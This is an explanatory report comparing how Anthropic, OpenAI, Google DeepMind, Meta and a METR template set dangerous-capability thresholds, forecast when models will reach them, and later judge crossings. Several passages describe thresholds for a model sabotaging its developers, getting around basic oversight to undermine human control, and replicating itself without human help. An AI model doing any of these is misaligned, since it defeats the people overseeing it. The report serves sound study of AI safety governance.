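# How AI developers estimate dangerous capability thresholds in advance and how they later judge that a model has crossed them

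## What a capability threshold is and when it is applied

A frontier safety policy describes how an AI company will test its most advanced models for dangerous abilities and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The earliest policies date from late 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Besides the large American developers, the publishers include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

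A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies contain such thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls critical capability levels. The most common ones concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, meaning AI that can do, or greatly speed up, the work of AI researchers.

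A developer that sets a capability threshold promises to take certain measures if a model reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a developer will tighten security, control access and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Holden Karnofsky, whose account of these "if-then commitments" appears in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), argued that people can prepare this way without first agreeing on whether the danger is close. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a clear trigger keeps companies from paying for safeguards too early or adding them too late.

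All of this depends on someone judging correctly that X has happened, because a developer that recognises the ability late will also be late to protect the public. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released if its safeguards are good enough, which the Forum treats as a separate, later question.

### One threshold, from wording to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual sequence in setting its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry: it starts from severe harm, then describes an ability that could lead there. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known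 biological or chemical threats. The threshold is based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources open to them.

No company can test that threshold directly, since the full test would be to have novices make a weapon. OpenAI instead uses proxy tests, which measure something easier to test as a stand-in for the dangerous ability. Its tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. For each automated test, the company sets an indicative threshold beforehand, which is a score that counts as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. A proxy test stops being useful for comparing models once it is saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer tells them apart.

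An advance estimate is any statement, made before the formal decision, of whether or when a model will reach a threshold, or how far it is from one. METR quotes one from OpenAI, which said that without safeguards, its research agent, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2025, as its models came closer to the High threshold, OpenAI announced the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards and testing.

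Developers test models during development and again before release. The tests depend heavily on elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses a dangerous question, at the highest settings and with the company's best software for letting the model use tools. It still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as questioning by experts or a study in a real laboratory.

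OpenAI then reaches a verdict, its formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold or has not, or ask for more research. If no automated score passes its indicative threshold, the committee may end its review there. A score above that threshold is not enough to establish that the model has crossed, because the committee weighs all the available evidence. The committee makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. A model at High needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, and tighter security for the files that contain it. OpenAI starts work on these measures as soon as a model looks likely to cross, which may be well before the verdict.

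### Estimates before the verdict, judgements after it

A developer therefore applies the same threshold twice, first to estimate how close its models are to crossing it and later to decide whether a model has crossed it. Advance estimates come in three kinds.

A forecast concerns a model that does not yet exist. For example, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was close to having systems that would "soon" be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm, but it did not give a date or a probability.

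An early warning concerns a model that the developer is already building or testing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", its highest cybersecurity threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. By then the company had moved to stricter security controls and begun pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet them. This comes close to precautionary treatment, in which a developer applies a threshold's safeguards without deciding that the model has reached it.

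A developer may estimate how far a model is from reaching a threshold. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, the company could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Measuring that distance requires a scale, but there is no generally accepted scale for dangerous ability. One substitute is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. For example, using three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold. Such an increase measures how much more went into a model, but only indirectly indicates what the model can do.

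Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines an alert threshold as a test result or other sign, set below a critical capability level, that indicates a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the critical level, the company may adjust the alert threshold. Such judgements are least reliable near the critical level, where they matter most. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* accepts modest gains in test scores when a model is clearly far from danger, but warns that near a threshold a small gain could mean real progress towards the dangerous ability.

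Developers judge whether a model has crossed a threshold when they release it, and they may revise that judgement after people have used the model. There is good reason to expect revisions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools, often soon after a launch, so people may be able to draw out an ability months later that nobody could on release day. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a risk report every three to six months that covers all models publicly available at the time and discusses whether they have crossed the relevant thresholds.

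### The five parts of a working definition

An early estimate and a later verdict can be compared only if "reached the threshold" means the same thing in both. The threshold's wording rarely guarantees that. The meaning is fixed by a working definition, which sets out the measure, test conditions, standard of evidence and rule for combining results, and who decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

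Developers first choose how to measure dangerous capability. They can compare a new model's general test scores with those of an older model they consider safe. They can test one skill that experts regard as the main obstacle for an attacker, such as laboratory technique. Or they can have novices attempt a harmless imitation of the whole task, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed. The general comparison works only if broad scores track dangerous skill, and the single-skill test works only if the experts picked the right obstacle. A trial with people needs neither assumption, but it costs far more, and the organisers give volunteers a laboratory and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to find alone. The results also depend on the baseline, since OpenAI measures help against the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI.

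The test conditions specify which version of the model the developer tests, which tools it has, and which safeguards are switched on. A model that refuses every question about viruses will score badly on a virology test, however much it knows. The user's skill also matters, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that companies often leave unclear whether their cybersecurity thresholds refer to use by a novice or an expert.

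The developer also needs a standard of evidence for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Under a rule-out standard, the developer treats the threshold as reached unless the evidence shows that it hasn't been, while under a positive-evidence standard, the developer treats it as not reached until the evidence shows that it has. The two standards lead to the same verdict when results are clear, but to opposite verdicts when results are ambiguous, as they often are close to a threshold.

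Different tests seldom agree, so a developer also needs a way to combine their results. If a weapon requires five skills and the model lacks one, a developer may reasonably conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. Under that reasoning, a model counts as dangerous only if it passes every test. A more cautious developer might act on any single alarming score. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment", which commits it to neither rule.

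Finally, someone decides how the threshold applies to a model at a particular time. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At other developers, it can be unclear who does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve policies and could not establish who had the final decision or a veto over significant actions such as a pause in development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still reported that the leading developers' policies sometimes lacked clear decision authority. The timing matters because a partly trained model and the tools around it may differ considerably from the finished product and its tools.

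An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. A company has a threshold for models that "substantially help" a novice make a known pathogen. It uses two written tests, one on laboratory troubleshooting and one on planning experiments. The cutoff on each test is 60 out of 100, the average score of specialists. Two groups in the company assess the same finished model.

| | Planning team, March | Release committee, June |
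|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Both written tests, line at 60 | Both written tests, line at 60 |
| Version and tools | Customer version, which refuses many questions; no web search | Version that does not refuse; web search |
| Evidence needed | Reached only if the tests show it | Reached unless the tests exclude it |
| Combining results | Both scores must pass 60 | One score above 60 is enough |
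| Who decides, and when | Researchers, for next year's budget | Executives, before release |
| Scores | 35 and 30 | 68 and 52 |
| Conclusion | Far from the threshold | Over the threshold |

Nobody retrained the model or changed the tests or the cutoff between March and June. Removing the refusals and adding web search raised both scores. Under the March rule, the model would still have been below the threshold in June, because 52 is less than 60. The committee might have reached yet another answer if it had run a trial with real novices.

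Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI defines its High cybersecurity threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the additional harm expected from the model. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

### Where the gap usually lies

Developers seldom publish numerical forecasts, so their advance estimates are hard to check against what happened. The Frontier Model Forum describes the prediction of capabilities as a "nascent" science and advises readers to treat projections as indicative only. Thresholds rarely contain numbers either. Jackson and colleagues found that the cybersecurity thresholds generally lack probabilities and rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". But Magic, a company that builds coding models, set its cybersecurity threshold partly at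 a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI's 2023 draft proposed a more than twofold gain in an attacker's productivity. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could find no stated reason.

For this reason, the gap is often between a threshold's wording and its proxy tests rather than between a forecast and an outcome. A company that sets an indicative threshold claims in advance that a model with that score may be able to do the dangerous thing. But a model may answer every written question and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, or it may fail the test and still help an attacker in a way nobody thought to examine. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened because companies, as Anterola and colleagues note, often rely on internal tests that they do not share.

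Preregistration, in which a developer writes down its questions, scoring and analysis before testing begins, would narrow the gap. Some developers sometimes do this. The Frontier Model Forum considers it sometimes undesirable, because evaluators often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it, and Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Both are fair descriptions of a young science, but they leave the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold free to decide how to interpret a score after they have seen it.

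## What current policies say about estimating and judging

Four of the largest developers publish rules for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic has used version 3.4 of its policy since 8 July 2026, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April. Meta published the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April.

OpenAI's rules are less settled. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, when the company expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, still linked to the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards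 safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants developers to complete before they continue a frontier training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy issued in May, explains how the company meets its legal duties and gives more detail on its standard of evidence.

Set out by the five parts of a working definition, the four companies' rules look like this:

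| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | No fixed tests; evidence and arguments in a Risk Report | Automated proxy tests with preset scores; deep dives if needed | "Early warning" tests, expert assessments and other evidence | Contribution to a threat scenario; preset scores for some cybersecurity tests |
| Test conditions | Assessors choose | Variant that almost never refuses, highest settings, best available tools | Tools and computing power that users are likely to add | Usually before safeguards; tools and further training depend on the planned release |
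| Standard of evidence | Differs between thresholds | No fixed rule; has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out | No general rule; one level has rule-out wording | Low scores rule danger out; high cybersecurity scores count as "high" risk until further tests |
| Combining results | Overall argument | "Holistic judgment" | Overall assessment, partly subjective | One threat scenario is enough for "high" |
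| Who decides, and when | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, every three to six months | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by a committee, before release | No named role for the verdict; assessment before first outside release | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk, before release |

### Measures and baselines

Anthropic is the least specific about how to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since it does not name the deciding tests in advance, it asks for a strong argument about safety alongside the test results in its Risk Reports. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good assessment looks like, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. Two successive Risk Reports could use different tests for the same threshold without breaching the policy. A model might then seem to have moved closer to the threshold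 only because the company changed the tests.

One of Anthropic's thresholds also depends on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage making a later catastrophe much more likely. A model could cross this threshold just because a company gave it more access, which nobody could predict by forecasting test scores.

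Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, describes threat scenarios that could lead to it, lists the abilities each scenario would require, and designs tests for those abilities. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so in much less time or for much less money. A model reaches the "high" threshold if its release could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor in a given outcome". It reaches "critical" if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if its release could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta gives no numerical cutoff for "substantially contribute" or "uniquely enable".

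Meta's judgment of a model also depends on how it plans to release it. If Meta plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it tests what outsiders could achieve by training the model further. If users can reach the model only through Meta's own products, Meta tests it with tools and supporting software but without further training. The same model can therefore be rated "high" for one release and "moderate or lower" for another. An estimate made for a closed product no longer applies if Meta later decides to publish the weights.

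OpenAI and Google measure a model's help against fixed baselines. Anthropic does the same in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The amount of help needed to cross these thresholds therefore stays the same as the technology improves.

Meta's baseline is less stable. Meta compares its cybersecurity scenarios with what attackers could do without frontier AI, but it defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If, for example, 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 40% with last year's model and 45% with a new one, the new model adds 35 percentage points over the internet but only five over last year's model. If each new model adds only a little uplift over the last, a company's models could go well past a danger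 level without any single study finding much uplift.

The High threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reappears almost word for word as "Tier 2" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the two policies have different purposes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far less than the severe harm, with thousands of victims, that the *Preparedness Framework* is meant to prevent. A committee could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions under the two policies about whether a model helps novices enough to matter.

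### How much evidence a verdict needs

OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", which means they should seldom raise a false alarm (precision) and seldom miss a model that has crossed the capability threshold (recall). For any given test, improving one usually worsens the other, because a lower indicative threshold catches more dangerous models and also more harmless ones. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI does not settle which error it would rather make.

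OpenAI writes in the governance framework that some tests can help rule out that a model is over a threshold, and that it has sometimes treated models as over one, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. That is a rule-out standard, but OpenAI says it did this "out of an abundance of caution" and does not commit to doing so every time.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. After more tests, it said on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had more evidence by then, but it had also moved from asking whether it could rule out a crossing to asking whether one had happened. An earlier forecast of when OpenAI would reach Critical could therefore be scored against either date.

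Anthropic's standard varies with the threshold. The threshold for sabotage by a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is met if such sabotage is "plausible". The automated-research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models have the required ability or effect. Ambiguous evidence would therefore tend to put a model over the sabotage threshold but not the automated-research one. Even a strict standard that required developers to rule out a capability would still involve judgement. When it decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier automated-research threshold, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

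Google writes the rule-out standard into one threshold. A model reaches the "stealth and situational awareness" level if its reasoning lets it understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google's other levels don't include this wording. The company says only that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

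Meta designed its first round of tests to show that a risk is absent. If a model does poorly, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". If it does well, Meta runs harder and more realistic tests, such as trials with people or attacks by expert testers. This saves money because most models never need the expensive tests, but it works only if every dangerous model would do well in the cheap first round. Mistakes in that round are the least likely to be noticed, because Meta doesn't run the harder tests on models that do poorly.

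Companies give the people who weigh this evidence different amounts of freedom. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, although the board can reverse their decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report by themselves, but they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if their case rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessment and assigns the risk level with the Chief AI Officer.

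The policies also differ on timing. OpenAI, Google and Meta assess a new frontier model before its general release. Anthropic requires a discussion of its thresholds only in its Risk Reports, which do not accompany each new model. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not explicitly require a verdict on every threshold.

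### From an alert to a verdict at Google DeepMind

Google has the most detailed procedure for what happens between a warning and a decision on whether a model has reached a critical capability level. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google carries out a critical capability assessment. This consists mainly of early warning evaluations, which test the abilities Google thinks an attacker would need. If the results reach an alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical capability level, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, with outside experts if necessary. Most plans will apply stronger safeguards, but a plan may move the alert threshold instead.

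Google repeats the full assessment for an updated model only if the gain in capability could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model acceptable. It first checks whether the new version is materially more capable, using evidence such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run a light version of the early warning tests. Google can also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After an alert, it has no deadline for deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

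An alert threshold depends on a forecast of how much models will improve before the next assessment. In a hypothetical case, experts believe that a score of 70 on some test corresponds to the critical level, and they expect scores to rise by at most 8 points between assessments, so they set the alert at 62. A model that scores 61 does not trigger the alert, and if the experts are right, it will score no more than 69 by the next assessment. If it gains 15 points instead, it will score 76, and the company will have passed the critical level without a warning.

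The 8-point safety buffer therefore depends on estimates of both the score that marks real danger and the pace of progress. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. The framework gives no numbers for any alert threshold, so outsiders cannot check either estimate.

In April 2026 Google also introduced tracked capability levels, which are separate from alerts. A tracked level is a capability threshold for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Google has set two: one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the stealth level described above. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining severe risk is acceptable. The tracked level for weapons gives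 Google an earlier point at which to act, but the company defines alert thresholds only for critical levels.

### When a score is the threshold

A developer could avoid much of this interpretation by making a test score the threshold. Meta does this in part for cybersecurity. It first gives a model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a single, lightly defended system to find a hidden piece of text. Meta measures pass@10, the probability that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta concludes that its risk is "moderate or lower". If the model scores 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk "high" and does not release it in the planned form before finishing harder tests.

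A model that fails six times out of seven can still trigger the harder tests. If it solves a challenge with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A threshold this low suits a warning because an attacker can also try ten times. But a model that always solves three quarters of the challenges and never solves the rest also scores 75%, and it may be dangerous in quite different ways.

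After the warning, Meta again relies on judgement, guided by concrete examples. A model may reach "high" if, in ten attempts, it completes an attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off the standard alarms. It may also reach "high" by exploiting a critical flaw in popular software, where "critical" means that the exploit could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Meta withholds certain tests from the teams that train its models so that they cannot fit a model to the questions, even by accident.

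METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, goes further by leaving almost nothing to interpret. A company that adopts it sets maximum scores on public benchmarks of general ability and of skills relevant to biology, hacking and AI research. The company stays under light rules while its best model scores below all of these limits and has no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model reaches any one limit, the company begins fuller testing at once.

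Under the template, the company also forecasts when its models will reach those scores. It fits scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, and estimates how much more computation a model would need to pass each score. Every three to six months it gives its scores and estimates to an outside auditor, and it sends regular forecasts to its chief executive and staff.

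Suppose that a model scores 40, the threshold is 60, and each tripling of computation has added 10 points. The company would expect a model trained with nine times the computation to reach the threshold. If that model scores only 55, everyone can see that the forecast was 5 points too high. If the threshold were instead "meaningful assistance", a company that expected a crossing and did not find one could blame the forecast, the tests or the committee's reading of "meaningful", and outsiders could not tell which was wrong. Using the same score to forecast and to judge makes forecasters accountable, and over several models it would show how far to trust them.

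METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", and the reference scores in its template illustrate the problem. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%, or about 73% of the expert score. On BioLP-Bench, another laboratory protocol test, the average expert scored 38.4% and GPT-4o scored 20%, or about half the expert score. GPT-4o's ProtocolQA score also came from pooling 32 answers, while its BioLP-Bench score came from a single attempt. A company could therefore call the same model fairly close to expert level or far below it, depending on which benchmark its policy used.

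METR limits the damage by setting the lines low and using them only to start fuller testing. Its thresholds for truly hazardous abilities are still stated in words, and a company must treat one as reached unless it has reasonably strong evidence otherwise. The template also has the company publish two scores for each hazardous ability. The company is confident that a model scoring below the lower one lacks the ability, and the higher one is its best guess at how a model with the ability would score. Models that score between the two need closer study, and outsiders can see from the gap how unsure the company is.

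Benchmark scores seem best used to trigger further tests. If the threshold for those tests is too low, the developer spends some extra money, whereas a wrong threshold for the final verdict could put a dangerous model on the market. Even as a first filter, a benchmark will miss any danger it does not measure. Numerical thresholds can also be based on other measures. Magic's threshold of a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks is closer to real harm, but someone has to estimate what attackers pay, so much of the judgement is still needed.

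OpenAI may also be moving towards a shared scale. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is among the easiest measures to forecast because it tends to improve smoothly as training computation grows, but it is only distantly related to any particular danger. The proposal does not specify where the threshold should lie.

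### Which policies require an advance estimate

In practice, Google requires an advance estimate, because it cannot set an alert threshold without estimating how fast its models will improve. It also comes closest of the four developers to using the same measure for the estimate and the later judgment. Its early warning tests show how near a model is to a critical level, and Google calls them the "most direct evidence" of whether the model has reached that level. But the estimate and the judgment can still rest on different evidence, because assessors can add expert opinion and outside evidence to the test results at either stage. Google can also move the alert threshold between the two stages.

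For every frontier model, Meta requires an outline of the abilities it anticipates and a "reference class" of comparable models, its own or other companies', chosen on factors such as expected computation and intended use. Meta checks the new model against these expectations during training and later publishes test results for the comparison models. The estimate concerns how the new model will compare with others, but the later judgment concerns its contribution to a threat scenario, so Meta could predict the scores perfectly and still be wrong about the risk level. The two steps use the same measure only if Meta forecasts results on the tests it later uses to judge risk, which it has not committed to do.

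OpenAI's framework relies on forecasts but does not explain how to make them. It covers any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, so someone has to estimate that chance before testing begins. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it must choose a partly trained version to assess. If it forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it must put extra safeguards in place before the model gets there. Yet the framework does not require OpenAI to give a probability or a date, or to publish a record of the forecast. The forecast also does not have to refer to the indicative thresholds, although these are fixed in advance and would be the natural thing to predict.

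Anthropic's current policy has no general requirement to estimate when a model will cross a threshold or how far it is from one, although earlier versions asked for an argument about that distance. The nearest equivalent is the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic may consider met partly on the basis of progress it expects. Since this forecast is part of the judgement, it cannot serve as an independent check on it. Anthropic commits to reviewing its past Risk Reports, including changes to safeguards, decisions to use models internally and missed safety goals, but the policy does not require it to check whether its earlier judgements of capability were right.

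## How thresholds and tests were changed after being set

By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. OpenAI had replaced its first framework and was rewriting the second, and Google had published a third edition and then extended it. A company that rewrites a threshold may forecast a crossing under one wording and judge the model under another. Assessing a change therefore requires knowing what the old and new rules measure and whether a model was close to the threshold at the time.

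### Anthropic gives up fixed tests

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 relied on tests that the company specified beforehand and its board approved. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with an "affirmative case", an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic made the change because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them all.

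Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to argue that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic had to map the likeliest ways of misusing the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from a version without safety training, and to forecast informally how scores would change before the next round of tests. If the argument fell short, Anthropic would treat the model as over the threshold. The amendment gave the company more freedom to choose its tests. But it also made ambiguous results count against the model, whereas a model that scored below the line would have been cleared under a fixed test, even a bad one.

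The original policy also required testers to use 1% as much computing power for elicitation as was used in training. Since October 2024, they have instead had to match the effort they expect from attackers. The new rule makes more sense, because 1% of a $100 million training run is $1 million, more than many attackers could spend, while 1% of a $1 million run is $10,000. But an auditor can check a percentage far more easily than a guess about attackers' effort.

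Anthropic relaxed a third rule outright. Under the original policy, a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to keep itself running and spread without human help, would have required ASL-3, the company's stricter set of safeguards. After the change, this ability was only a checkpoint that prompted more tests and faster preparation. Version 2.2 defined the checkpoint as completing a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic said the abilities it originally had in mind did not require ASL-3. It did not name any model that was close to the old threshold.

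The next change came in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it had to define tests for ASL-4 by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Anthropic still had to show that such a model was far from the next thresholds, but it could now design the tests for them after seeing the model.

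Version 2.2 took effect eight days before that release. It did not change the thresholds, but it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft made little difference to the risk. That may be right, but the company changed the requirement shortly before it had to meet it.

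### What a sixfold buffer buys

In October 2024 Anthropic also dropped its requirement that a test give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. This safety buffer was meant to be wider than the gap between full tests, which Anthropic ran after each fourfold increase.

The time this allows depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, a *k*-fold increase takes 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months. The table applies this formula to three growth rates. Anthropic uses the ninefold rate to illustrate ordinary progress and the 81-fold rate to illustrate progress at twice that speed. The 35-fold rate is its rough estimate for 2018 to 2024, the product of yearly gains of 4.2-fold from computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training.

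| Yearly growth in effective compute | Fourfold step between tests | Sixfold buffer | Time left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 35-fold | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level in one round of tests, and nobody tests it again until its effective compute has grown fourfold. A further 1.5-fold increase would then bring it to the threshold. The company would have about two months to finish its safeguards if effective compute grows ninefold a year, or about one month if it grows 81-fold a year.

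Anthropic also set a time limit for retesting, because it could not convert better prompts, tools and fine-tuning into effective compute. It tested again once three months of such improvements had built up. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, saying the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. At the 35-fold rate, total progress multiplies effective compute by 2.4 in three months and by 5.9 in six. If the fourfold trigger missed this progress, the longer interval would have used up almost all of the old buffer.

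Using a buffer also requires converting effective compute into test scores. Suppose that danger begins at a score of 60 and that each tripling of effective compute adds 10 points. A sixfold increase then adds about 16 points, so the alarm should be set at 44. But if scores rise faster near 60, at 20 points per tripling, a model that scores 43, just below the alarm, will score about 68 by the next round of tests.

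Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping the number, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. But the informal forecasts that replaced it depend on the same immature science and are harder to check. Outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had kept a sixfold margin, whereas "sufficiently far" from a threshold has no agreed size. Version 2.2 allowed, but did not require, the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model was only just below a threshold.

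### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two automated-research thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only the higher one and defined it as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. That same month, the company had struggled to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the lower threshold. A future model that could replace an entry-level researcher but not double the pace of progress would have crossed the lower threshold under the old policy, but would not cross the remaining automated-research threshold under the new one.

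Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly come near a threshold but tests cannot show whether it has crossed it. For such cases, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy already required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 replaced this rule with an account of the overall risk. This suits a gradual rise in ability better than a yes-or-no judgment, but makes it harder to say that an earlier forecast was wrong. Anthropic changed the automated-research threshold again in April and July.

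Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examine the rewritten policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached, because a declaration could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. If so, Anthropic's verdicts under the old policy deserve less trust, and it might judge more candidly under a policy with milder consequences. But the lower threshold had also required Anthropic to identify the risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to this, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same information. Anthropic also added the threshold for sabotage, which a model can reach with more moderate abilities.

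Its threshold for advanced biological and chemical weapons has had three wordings in fourteen months. In version 2.2 the test was whether a model could raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. In version 3.0 it was whether a model could "significantly help" attackers make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026 it has been whether a model can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

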